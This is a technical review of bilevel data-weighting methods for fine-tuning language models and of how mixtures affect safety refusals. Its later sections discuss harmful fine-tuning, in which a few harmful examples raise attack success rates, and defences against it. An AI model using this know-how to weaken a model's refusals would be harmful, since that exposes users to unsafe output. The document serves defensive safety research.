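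### The convergence theorem

Pan and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help. After *K* iterations, the average squared size of the hypergradient is at most proportional to $K^{-2/7}$. At this slow rate, halving the size of the hypergradient could take 128 times as many iterations. The proof also doesn't establish the paper's claim that the method ensures optimal weights, because weights that no small change improves can still be worse than very different ones.

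The evidence that ScaleBiO works on language models is experimental, because the proof does not cover them. Like Ivanova and Ablin, it assumes that the training loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. For instance, reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves a network's output unchanged, so any best setting of the parameters has many equivalents. The theorem also has γ grow as $K^{1/7}$, which would reach 100 only for a run of 10¹⁴ iterations, whereas the experiments fixed γ at 10 or 100 and made three passes over the data.

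### Small tests with known answers

Pan and colleagues first tested ScaleBiO on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, using mixtures for which they knew roughly what the weights should be. In the first test, one source contained 1,000 clean examples from Alpaca and the other contained 9,000 whose answers they had replaced with a single full stop. The validation set was 1,000 clean examples. ScaleBiO gave the corrupted source very little weight, even though it was nine times larger. This was an easy case because every bad answer was identical and useless, whereas harmful answers are fluent and often resemble good ones.

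In the second test, the sources were 40,000 English and 40,000 Chinese examples, and the validation set was 60% Chinese. Fan and colleagues' result on matching mixtures implies that the best weights are 0.6 for Chinese and 0.4 for English, and ScaleBiO came close to them. In the third test, both sources used the same instructions, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and an older model wrote them in the other. ScaleBiO raised the weight of the GPT-4 answers, which made up only a tenth of the training data.

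### Conversation and mathematics

For the conversation tests, the researchers collected 18 sources with about 4.2 million examples. Nine were general instruction and chat datasets, and the other nine were versions of Alpaca in languages such as Korean and Portuguese, included as irrelevant data. They scored the final models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in English, with GPT-4o grading the answers from 0 to 10. The validation set contained 1,200 examples that GPT-4 wrote to imitate MT-Bench questions, so it resembled the test much more closely than most developers could arrange.

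The mathematics experiment used ten sources with 2.4 million examples, covering mathematics, coding and general instructions. Each method chose 20,000 of them for training. The researchers learned the weights using 1,400 validation examples from six other datasets, including GSM8K and a set of competition problems like those in MATH. The two tests were GSM8K and MATH, scored by the percentage of correct answers.

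| Model | MT-Bench, uniform | MT-Bench, ScaleBiO | GSM8K, uniform | GSM8K, ScaleBiO | MATH, uniform | MATH, ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.11 | 7.12 | 53.6 | 56.2 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 6.66 | 7.76 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.31 | 7.51 | 56.3 | 59.4 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | – | 78.1 | 87.1 | 54.0 | 59.8 |

Uniform weighting is a weak baseline. The researchers also tested LESS, which selects examples by their estimated influence on a target task, and RHO-LOSS, which favours examples on which the model in training has a higher loss than a separate reference model. On the three smaller models, ScaleBiO beat the best of these three methods by 0.13 to 0.42 points on MT-Bench and by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points in mathematics. On the 32-billion-parameter model, LESS and RHO-LOSS ran out of memory, so ScaleBiO could be compared only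 with uniform weighting.

Results were more mixed on harder problems. The researchers fine-tuned a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and tested it on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With one attempt per question, ScaleBiO's data raised the score from 26.7% to 33.3%, or two more questions. When the model combined 64 attempts per question, ScaleBiO and uniform weighting both scored 33.3%.

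### Different models, different weights

The learned weights varied widely between model families, even with the same sources and goal. For conversation, the largest weight was 0.711 on WildChat (real chatbot conversations) for Llama-3-8B, 0.945 on SlimOrca (instructions) for Qwen-2-7B, and 0.986 on Airoboros for GPT-NeoX-20B. The weights were more alike within the Llama family. WildChat's weight was also 0.711 for a version of Llama-3 expanded to 13 billion parameters. Training Llama-3-70B with the weights learned on the 8-billion-parameter model raised its MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 8.05.

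Pan and colleagues suspect that the learned weights differ between model families because the models were pre-trained on different data and so have different gaps to fill. If so, a developer has to learn new weights for each model instead of reusing published ones. The weights for Gemma-2-9B are hard to reconcile with the idea that the method simply finds good data. The three largest were for the Portuguese, Korean and Italian versions of Alpaca, which were included as irrelevant sources. Gemma also improved the most over uniform weights on MT-Bench.

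In mathematics, the weights were much closer to equal. For Qwen-2-7B, the three largest weights summed to 0.359, compared with 0.3 under equal weighting, and every source must have had at least about 0.03. The GSM8K score still rose by nine points, which is surprising for such a small change. Small changes in the mixture may matter more than expected, or other differences between the runs may explain some of the gain.

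Pan and colleagues warn that choosing weights to minimise a single loss may produce models that "neglect other aspects, such as safety or ethics". They recommend combining several objectives in the loss and doing further safety training afterwards. The warning applies to their own experiments, which use validation sets of conversation or mathematics questions. The loss on these questions does not measure whether a source weakens refusals, so the method may increase the weight of a source that does, if that source also improves the model's answers.

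### When the weights collapse

ScaleBiO updates the weights and the model together, so its weights may also become too concentrated. Ivanova and Ablin illustrate the problem with a small regression task. The training points came from two clusters that followed different linear rules, and the validation points came only from the first cluster. When the solver fully retrained the model after each change to the weights, it spread the weight almost evenly over the first cluster and gave almost none to the second. When it updated the model and the weights together, only a few points kept any weight, and the model was less accurate because it learned from so little data.

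The update rule makes such a collapse hard to reverse. Mirror descent multiplies each weight by a positive factor, so a weight that reaches zero stays there, and any solution with all the weight on one example is a fixed point. Ivanova and Ablin also prove that joint updates follow the exact solution if the weights change slowly enough relative to the model.

Their analysis concerns weights on individual examples. A collapse onto one source is less damaging, because that source may still contain thousands of examples, but it loses whatever the model could have learned from the others. It is unclear whether ScaleBiO's most concentrated weights are such a collapse. For Qwen-2-7B, the weight of 0.945 on SlimOrca may have been the best choice for MT-Bench. One way to check would be to repeat the run with slower updates to the weights and see whether they spread out.

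Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, made the penalty method more stable with three changes. They update *u*, *w* and the weights one at a time, for several steps each. At the start of each round they reset *w* to equal *u*, so that it begins close to fully trained. They also use a learning rate for the weights as low as a tenth of the model's. In ScaleBiO's GPT-2 experiments, the learning rate for the weights was a thousand times the model's. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Verma and colleagues train a small network that computes the weights, whereas ScaleBiO trains the logits directly.

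Their paper also directly compares source weights with finer ones. The researchers trained models for conversations with many turns, such as selling a car or playing Twenty Questions, on a mixture of recorded and synthetic conversations. ScaleBiO learned one weight for each kind of data, while the new method, BOOST, gave every conversation its own weight. The researchers tested both on small training sets in six combinations of task and training method. Source weights did better than unweighted data in all six, and BOOST did better than source weights in five. In an online shopping task, for example, models trained with one method met an average of 23% of the buyer's requirements with unweighted data, 35% with source weights and 40% with BOOST. With the same training method, source weights scored slightly higher than BOOST in the car sales task, at 41.6 to 40.9. Some of these gaps are no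 larger than the margin of error.

BOOST gave different weights to conversations from the same source. It raised the weights of some synthetic conversations and lowered those of some recorded ones, a pattern that one weight per source can't reproduce.

### When training has many solutions

The bilevel formulation treats $\theta^*(p)$ as a single set of parameters, but a large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well. *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where these solutions form a connected surface. Two points on the surface have the same training loss but can have very different validation losses, so the source weights $p$ alone don't determine the validation loss, which the developer wants to minimise.

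They resolve the ambiguity optimistically. Among all the solutions $S(p)$ that training could reach under the weights *p*, they take the one with the lowest validation loss:

$$F(p) = \min_{\theta \in S(p)} L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

*F* has a well-defined gradient if exactly one solution is best for the current weights and all nearby weights. This gradient is the earlier hypergradient with $H^{-1}$ replaced by the pseudoinverse of *H*, which ignores the directions along the surface, where the training loss is flat and *H* has no inverse. If two solutions tie for best, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is chosen, and *F* may have a kink there with no gradient. Masiha and colleagues construct an example with infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small range of weights. Their results assume that every local minimum of the training loss is equally good, which is much weaker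 than strong convexity but still a strong assumption for a language model.

Their method, HG-MS, generates several candidate models under the current weights, selects the one with the lowest validation loss, and computes the hypergradient there. They prove that a version of it converges, but the bound on the number of computations grows at least as fast as the 42nd power of the accuracy required. They describe this bound as a worst-case guarantee, not a practical estimate of running time. For language models, they use a version that needs much less computation, in which each candidate is only one training step away from the current model. These candidates cover little of the solution surface, so choosing among them is closer to picking whichever of a few random batches happened to give the lowest validation loss.

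Masiha and colleagues first repeated two of the GPT-2 tests. With clean and corrupted sources, ScaleBiO gave the clean source a weight of 0.922 and had a test loss of 2.443, while HG-MS gave it 0.962 and had a loss of 2.437. With the two languages, HG-MS had the lower test loss, 2.298 against 2.371, although it gave Chinese a weight of only 0.514, compared with ScaleBiO's 0.623. Equal weights gave a loss of 2.407. Since HG-MS's weights were also almost equal, most of its advantage must have come from something else in the procedure, perhaps the selection of the model.

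The researchers then repeated the mathematics tests using LoRA, allowing each method that learns weights iteratively the same amount of time. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K questions answered correctly. The "one candidate" column gives results for HG-MS without the selection step.

| Model | Uniform | ScaleBiO | One candidate | HG-MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 66.2 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
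| Qwen-2-7B | 60.0 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.2 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 92.6 |

ScaleBiO did better than uniform weights on all four models, which is independent evidence that learned source weights can improve a model's mathematics. HG-MS did better than ScaleBiO, both here and on MATH, where its lead over uniform weights ranged from 0.6 points for Llama-3-8B to 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B. The methods were closer on MT-Bench, where HG-MS scored highest for Qwen-2-7B (6.92) and Gemma-2-9B (8.30), while ScaleBiO led HG-MS for Llama-3-8B, 7.36 to 7.33.

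The details of training matter at least as much as the choice of weighting method. In Masiha and colleagues' study, Gemma-2-9B scored 78.1 on GSM8K with uniform weights, while Pan and colleagues reported 59.4 for the same model with ScaleBiO. The ranking of methods also differed between the two studies. On Llama-3-8B, LESS scored below uniform weights in Pan and colleagues' GSM8K test but reached 74.5 in Masiha and colleagues' test, eight points above ScaleBiO. Masiha and colleagues used one random seed for all methods in the mathematics comparison, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

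The optimistic formulation is also risky because it scores weights by the best model that training could reach under them. The final model comes from a fresh training run on the sampled data, which has no step for selecting the best solution. If only some solutions preserve the model's refusals, weights that look safe during the search could still produce an unsafe model.

### Treating fine-tuning as a black box

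All the methods so far need the gradient of the training loss. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, drop this requirement. Their method, LeGo-BiO, treats fine-tuning as a procedure that takes in data weights and returns a model, and it needs no access to what happens in between. It changes one logit by a small amount *s*, runs fine-tuning again, and measures how the returned parameters have moved. Writing $\bar\theta(z)$ for the parameters returned under logits *z*, and $e_i$ for a change in the *i*th logit alone, the estimate is

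$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{\bar\theta(z) - \bar\theta(z - s\,e_i)}{s} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{val}}$$

This method follows directly from the chain rule and requires no Hessian, but the developer must run fine-tuning once for the current weights and once for each source. With the 18 sources in the MT-Bench experiment, each round of updates would take 19 runs. The developer also needs the fine-tuned parameters and the gradient of the validation loss, so the method would not work through a commercial fine-tuning service that keeps parameters private.

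Qiu and colleagues prove convergence without assuming strong convexity, though their main theorems still assume that fine-tuning has a unique solution. If fine-tuning always leaves the model somewhat undertrained, the source weights settle only near a good solution, at a distance that depends on the training error.

In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of assistant answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, so at least some of the data concerns safety. They split the training examples into a group of chosen answers and a group of rejected ones, and used only chosen answers for validation. A good method should therefore give more weight to the chosen group. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss similar to those of SOBA and two other methods with full access to the training objective, and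 did so faster than two of the three.

The researchers compared the methods by training loss and did not test how the resulting models responded to harmful requests. The chosen and rejected answers are also a poor stand-in for safe and unsafe data, because the labels show only which of two answers people preferred. A rejected answer may be harmless but unhelpful, and a chosen answer may be the less harmful of two bad ones.

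## What source weights can and cannot do for safety

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a safety-trained model with learned source weights and then counted how many harmful requests it refuses, though papers on fine-tuning appear so often that one may exist. The nearest results are from 2025 and 2026. Qiu and colleagues learned weights for two groups of partly safety-related answers but compared only training losses. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) tests safety, but it weights single examples rather than sources. Li, Liu and Xing (2025) came closest in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They learned weights for a mixture that included a safety source and gave the resulting models a safety score, but that score doesn't measure refusals.

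### Predicting the loss from the mixture

ScaleBiO adjusts the weights while the model trains. Li and colleagues instead fit a formula that predicts the validation loss of any mixture, then choose the mixture with the lowest prediction. Their validation set has a separate part for each source, and they minimise the sum of the losses on those parts. For a budget of *N* training tokens (words or word-fragments), the predicted loss on source *i*'s part is

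$$\hat L_i(p) = C_i\Big(p_i N + k_i\,[(1-p_i)N]^{r_i}\Big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

The first term in the large brackets is the amount of data from source *i*, and the second is the value of all the other data, converted into tokens of source *i*. As their sum grows, the loss falls towards a floor of $E_i$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

To estimate the five constants for each source, the researchers train a model on a small sample with equal amounts from every source. They then retrain it with one source at a third, half, twice and three times its original size, and do the same for each of the others. Six sources take 25 short runs. The sum of the predictions is convex in the weights, so a standard solver can find the best weights for a much larger budget. In tests with three sources, the resulting perplexity was on average only 0.66% above the best of 21 mixtures from a grid search.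 (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

The formula is better suited to balancing skills than to preserving safety. The convexity proof requires $k_i$ to be positive, which means the formula treats other data as always helping source *i*, so it cannot describe a source that weakens refusals. It also pools all the other sources, so it could not identify which one weakened them. The runs used to fit source *i*'s constants vary only the amount of source *i*. The value of the other data is the same in every run, so the fit cannot show how that value depends on the mixture.

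### Five times as much safety data

Li and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data. The sources were six of the skills defined by its creators. For Llama-3.1-70B, the learned weights raised the share of safety data from 4.65% to 25.25% and cut the share of mathematics from 57.77% to 12.81%. The table compares the learned weights with the original ones and with two simple rules, which take either equal numbers of tokens or equal numbers of examples from each source. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and HumanEval tests programming.

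| Weights | Safety share (%) | Safety perplexity | Safety score | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.65 | 2.214 | 47.4 | 86.1 | 65.3 | 44.5 | 61.1 |
| Equal tokens | 16.67 | 2.312 | 49.0 | 85.5 | 46.7 | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| Equal examples | 6.04 | 2.380 | 51.8 | 83.9 | 45.8 | 51.2 | 60.2 |
| Learned | 25.25 | 2.231 | 52.7 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 63.8 |

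The model trained with the learned weights had the highest safety score and the highest average, but it scored 5.7 points lower on GSM8K and 14.1 points lower on IFEval than the model trained with the original weights. The drop on IFEval is odd because the share of data for that skill rose from 2.05% to 15.63%. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the collection contains few such examples and the larger share meant repeating them many times.

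The extra safety data may explain little of the gain in the safety score. When training used equal numbers of examples from each source, the safety share was 6.04%, yet the model scored within a point of the one trained with learned weights. With equal numbers of tokens, the safety share was almost three times as large, but the score was lower. Perplexity on held-out safety data, which is part of what the method minimises, was also a poor guide to the safety score. It was lowest under the original weights, which had the worst safety score. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, however, the learned weights lowered the safety perplexity, and the safety score rose by 1.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

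The safety score averages accuracy on ToxiGen, which covers toxic statements, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A model could improve on both and still explain how to build a bomb. The study also did not test whether the weights preserve a model's existing refusals, because its goal was to build general-purpose assistants.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Orca, which has four sources, none specifically about safety. For Llama-3.1-70B, the learned weights lowered the average perplexity from 1.668 to 1.643, but the safety score fell from 51.1 to 44.3. In the other two models, the safety score fell by about a point or less. Li and colleagues attribute the poor match between perplexity and test scores to a validation set that did not resemble the tests. The drop in the 70B model's safety score is the kind of side effect that Pan and colleagues warned about.

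### What a source label hides

Lowering a source's weight reduces the harmful and useful examples drawn from it in the same proportion. Suppose a source has 10,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and its weight is set so that training uses each example about once. Halving the weight cuts the expected number of harmful examples from 200 to 100 and the expected number of useful ones from 9,800 to 4,900. Removing all the harmful examples requires a weight of zero, which also removes all the useful ones.

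The harmful examples may not even lower the source's weight. A source's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so its alignment is the average of theirs. Suppose the useful examples have an average alignment of 0.1 with a safety validation set, and the harmful ones −0.6. The source's alignment is then

$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times (-0.6) = 0.086$$

which is positive, so the source appears to help safety. The harmful examples would need an average alignment below −4.9 to make it negative. That is possible, because a safety-trained model gives harmful answers a low probability and their gradients can be large, but a developer can't count on it.

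Lowering a source's weight dilutes its harmful examples in the mixture, but dilution may not be enough. Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into Alpaca so that they made up only 1% of the data. After plain fine-tuning on this mixture, their five models had attack success rates between 70% and 93%.

The developer can weight examples more precisely by splitting the source into groups. Suppose a classifier flags 400 of the 10,000 examples, including 150 of the 200 harmful ones. The flagged group is 37.5% harmful and the rest about 0.5%. Giving the flagged group a weight of zero would remove three-quarters of the harmful examples and only 250 useful ones. But the result depends on how well the classifier detects harmful examples, and the moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried missed most of the harmful answers in one of their training sets.

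### Combining safety and task objectives

In the earlier three-source example, a validation set that tested only safety moved weight away from the useful task data. The developer can prevent this by including a task loss in the objective:

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) = \lambda L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the importance given to safety. Gradients add, so each source's combined alignment is λ times its safety alignment plus (1 − λ) times its task alignment. The formula of Li and colleagues similarly allows a multiplier on each part of the validation loss.

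Suppose the task, safety and tainted sources have task alignments of 0.8, 0 and 0.1. With λ at one half and the same step size as before, one softmax update from equal weights gives these results:

| Source | Safety alignment | Task alignment | Average | New weight, safety only | New weight, both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.413 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.392 |
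| Tainted | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.195 |

The task source now gains weight. The tainted source still loses weight, but less than before, because it helps the task slightly.

Averaging the objectives does not guarantee a balanced mixture. If the alignments stayed the same, repeated updates would move nearly all the weight to the task source, because its average is 0.05 higher than the safety source's. With λ above about 0.53, they would move it to the safety source instead. In a real run, the alignments would shift. If the task data began to weaken refusals, the safety loss and its gradient would grow, and the safety source would regain weight.

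Safety and the task can have unequal influence even when λ is one half. If the safety gradient starts out small, as it may in a safety-trained model, the task loss will largely determine the first updates.

The best mixture for an objective can also be hard to guess. When Li and colleagues validated only on medical questions, their method produced a mixture of 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical data. The resulting model answered 76.8% of the medical test questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for a model trained only on medical data.

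### Setting a limit on the safety loss

Instead of choosing λ, the developer can set a limit ε on the safety loss and minimise the task loss within it:

$$\min_p\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*(p)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*(p)) \le \varepsilon$$

A standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \mu\,(L_{\text{safe}} - \varepsilon)$, where μ is never negative. The algorithm raises μ when the safety loss is above the limit ε and lowers it when the loss is below. Each source's alignment is then its task alignment plus μ times its safety alignment.

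In this formulation, safety does not affect the weights until the model reaches the limit. With μ at zero, one update in the example gives weights of 0.51 for the task source, 0.23 for the safety source and 0.26 for the tainted source. The tainted source gets more weight than the safety source because it is slightly more useful for the task. A developer should therefore set the limit with some margin and still test the model's answers, because keeping the loss within the limit does not guarantee a low attack success rate. If no source teaches refusals, there may be no weights that satisfy the limit.

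### Adding a fixed share of safety data

A developer can also add a fixed share of safety data instead of learning weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *DataRx* by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from BeaverTails or Aegis, another public dataset. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over seven benign tasks and three sets of harmful prompts. "Balanced refusals" are refusals of harmful requests, sampled evenly across categories of harm.

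| Training data | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| With BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| With BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| With BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| With Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| With Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| With Aegis, DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

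Random examples from Aegis made all three models safer on average, while random examples from BeaverTails made them less safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples in BeaverTails. The dataset also supplied the harmful examples in Hu and colleagues' tests, so a random sample may well include unsafe answers. A learned source weight might do better here than a fixed share, though no one appears to have tried it. If the sampled BeaverTails answers pushed the model towards compliance, their gradient would tend to oppose that of a validation set of trusted refusals, and the source would lose weight.

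Paramkusham had a similar result with safety replay. Adding preferred answers from HH-RLHF to the specialist data raised the attack success rate by 0.096 on average in the two models with working refusals. The effect was also erratic. Three runs of Gemma-2 2B on financial data that differed only in random seed ended with rates of 0.020, 0.150 and 0.695.

The likely cause is that most of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies, not refusals. Training Gemma on those answers alone raised its rate from 0.015 to 0.245. For the legal and financial tasks, the replay runs also used more than four times as much task data, which could have contributed. But the largest average increase, 0.447, came with healthcare data, where the amount of task data was the same. The healthcare replay runs, however, used smaller batches and more examples in total, so they took more update steps.

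The original safety data would be a safer choice, but developers rarely release it, even for models whose parameters are public. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) generate substitutes with language models and mix them into the fine-tuning data. They report much less loss of safety, with similar task performance. However, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that too much safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests.

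### Choosing which safety examples to add

DataRx chooses examples that teach refusals the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues first checked this idea by dividing harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then pairing every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, fine-tuning with the prompts answered unsafely gave lower attack success rates than fine-tuning with those already refused.

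The full method replaces this yes-or-no division with a score:

1. Collect 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers. At each layer of the model, average the internal states for the refusals to get a refusal centre, and do the same for the compliant answers to get a compliance centre.
2. For any request and answer *d*, compute a refusal score $R(d)$. At each layer, this is the cosine similarity to the refusal centre minus the similarity to the compliance centre, and $R(d)$ is the average over all layers.
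3. For each candidate prompt $x_i$ with safe answer $y_i$, have the model write its own answer $\hat y_i$. Rank the candidates by $R(x_i, y_i) - R(x_i, \hat y_i)$ and keep those with the highest values.

In a separate test with 100 examples from Aegis, not accounting for the model's own answer raised Llama3's average attack success rate from 0.67% to 3.36%.

The gap between DataRx and random sampling overstates the benefit of the ranking, because DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests. The balanced sample has the same restriction, so it is a fairer comparison. DataRx still did better on average in all three models. Its advantage was 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails but only 1 to 3 points with Aegis, so ranking matters less when the safety data are good.

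Task accuracy generally stayed within about two percentage points, but lower attack success rates usually came with more refusals of harmless requests. DataRx scores examples on the model before fine-tuning, so it finds requests that the model already handles badly. These may differ from the requests that fine-tuning will make the model handle worse.

*SPARD* (2026) selects safety data by a different rule, which balances relevance to the user's task against diversity. It uses a determinantal point process, which scores a whole set of examples at once and gives lower scores to sets whose examples are similar. In a common form of this method, two examples with relevance $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ score $q_1^2 q_2^2(1-s^2)$. A pair with relevance 1 each and similarity 0.9 scores 0.19, while a less relevant but also less similar pair, with relevance 0.8 each and similarity 0.1, scores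 0.41.

After each training update on the user's data, SPARD checks whether the model has become less safe on the selected examples and, if so, moves the parameters back within a safety limit. Because this step changes the parameters directly, it can correct damage that no choice of source weights would prevent.

*SPARD* tested its method on Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on school maths and science questions under four kinds of harmful fine-tuning attack. It reports that the method had the lowest average attack success rates of the defences tested, more than 67% lower than those of plain fine-tuning, while keeping task accuracy high. The method also did better than mixing in safe examples at random.

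### Adjusting the penalty to the risk

Goel and colleagues' method, adaptive regularisation, starts from the usual penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities and strengthens it when the training data look risky. At step *t*, a detector gives the batch a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$(1-b_t)\,L_{\text{train}} + b_t\,L_{\text{penalty}}, \qquad b_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

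The detector is either a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt or a separate language model that judges the answers. Multiplying the training loss by $1-b_t$ is also a form of reweighting. The weight is 0.1 for a batch with the highest risk score and 0.9 for one with the lowest.

The researchers trained five models on Alpaca with harmful-data ratios from 1% to 9%. Averaged over all models and ratios, the attack success rate was 83% after plain fine-tuning, 7.4% with an earlier defence that uses fixed constraints, and 3.9% with adaptive regularisation. Fixed constraints therefore achieved most of the improvement in safety. Adaptive regularisation reduced usefulness only slightly, with an average win rate of 0.69 compared with 0.71 after plain fine-tuning.

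The method helped less after benign training on GSM8K. It lowered the attack success rate from 12.3% to 2.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 14.0% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B. A detector of harmful requests probably gives maths problems a low risk score, which would leave the penalty near its minimum. The version that reads internal states took no longer than plain fine-tuning and needed 25% more memory when it used stored outputs from the original model.

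These results do not show which method is best. Li and colleagues' safety score doesn't measure refusals, DataRx was tested only with benign task data, and the SPARD experiments involved deliberate attacks. The closest comparison is on Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on GSM8K, where adaptive regularisation lowered the attack success rate from 14.3% to 11.7% and DataRx with Aegis lowered it from 15.6% to 2.3%. But the learning rates, test prompts and judges differed, and only DataRx added refusals to the training data. Learned source weights still need to be compared with several fixed shares of safety data, using the same sources, model and training budget, and measuring refusals.

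## Weighting single examples against a safe reference set

Most of the direct evidence on whether reweighting preserves safety comes from two methods that weight single examples, SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler. SEAL uses a trusted validation set to rank the fine-tuning data, then trains a model on the highest-ranked part. The Bayesian Data Scheduler sets the weights during training. It also trains the model on the trusted examples, so its results combine the effects of weighting and safety replay.

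### SEAL's objective and the loss gap

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bilevel formulation as the source-weighting methods, but gives each of the *N* training examples its own logit $z_i$ and softmax weight $p_i$. The loss on example *i*, $\ell_i(\theta)$, is averaged over the tokens in its answer so that long answers don't have larger losses just because they are long. SEAL looks for the weights that give the trained model the lowest average loss, $L_{\text{safe}}$, on the trusted validation set.

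Like ScaleBiO, it replaces the inner problem with a penalty and keeps two copies of the model, both starting from the safety-trained parameters. Copy *u* trains only on the weighted fine-tuning data. Copy *w* trains on the validation set as well, by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{safe}}(w) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, \ell_i(w)$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the fine-tuning data count. At each step the method updates both copies and then adjusts the logits using the loss gap

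$$g_i = \ell_i(w) - \ell_i(u)$$

A large positive gap means the copy trained on safe data fits the example worse than the other copy, so the example probably conflicts with the safe data. On average, the logit update has the same form as ScaleBiO's, so an example loses weight if its gap is larger than the weighted average gap.

### The cheaper variant

A second copy of the model takes extra memory and computation, so Shen and colleagues used a variant without *u* in their experiments. This variant assumes that a large enough model could fit every training example almost perfectly. In that case, $\ell_i(u)$ is close to zero whatever the weights are, so the gap is approximately $\ell_i(w)$.

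The assumption is doubtful for these experiments. Shen and colleagues justify it by citing full-parameter fine-tuning, where the parameters vastly outnumber the examples, but they trained their larger models with LoRA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 6.9 million trainable parameters for 112,000 examples, or about 62 per example. Many requests also have several good answers, and a model can't give one of them a probability near 1 without memorising it. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) relies on a similar assumption in its theory. It notes that without the assumption, a developer may need extra training to estimate the lowest achievable training loss, and then subtract it. Copy *u* provides that estimate.

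Without *u*, an example loses weight if its loss is above average, whether or not the safe data caused the loss. In the Llama-3 experiment, γ started at zero and rose by 0.03 per pass for three passes, so the fine-tuning data never counted for more than 9% of the objective. The ranking therefore came close to measuring how well a model trained on the validation set predicts each example.

After ranking the data, SEAL discards the weights. The developer keeps a chosen percentage of the data, taking the highest-ranked examples first, and fine-tunes the original safety-trained model on them with equal weights. The final model does not train on the validation set. Because only the order matters, overly concentrated weights do less harm than they would if the final training run used them directly. But the developer must choose the percentage without knowing how much of the data is harmful.

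### The main test

For the main test, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. The validation set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. All the selection methods kept 80% of the fine-tuning data.

The table gives win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4, against a model fine-tuned on all the data, which scores 50 by definition. HEx-PHI is the set of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, HH contains test prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and SlimOrca measures performance on the useful task. DSIR selects the training examples whose short word sequences most resemble those in the validation set. SafeInstr is a form of safety replay that adds safety examples equal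 to 2–3% of the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI | Pythia-2.8B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 56.31 | 50.78 | 50.80 | 49.97 | 55.51 |
| DSIR | 53.95 | 57.57 | 55.84 | 56.37 | 50.38 |
| SafeInstr | 64.49 | 57.97 | 54.22 | 62.85 | 52.75 |
| SEAL | 69.29 | 60.22 | 53.88 | 61.50 | 54.51 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 77.28 | 67.19 | 53.91 | 64.87 | – |

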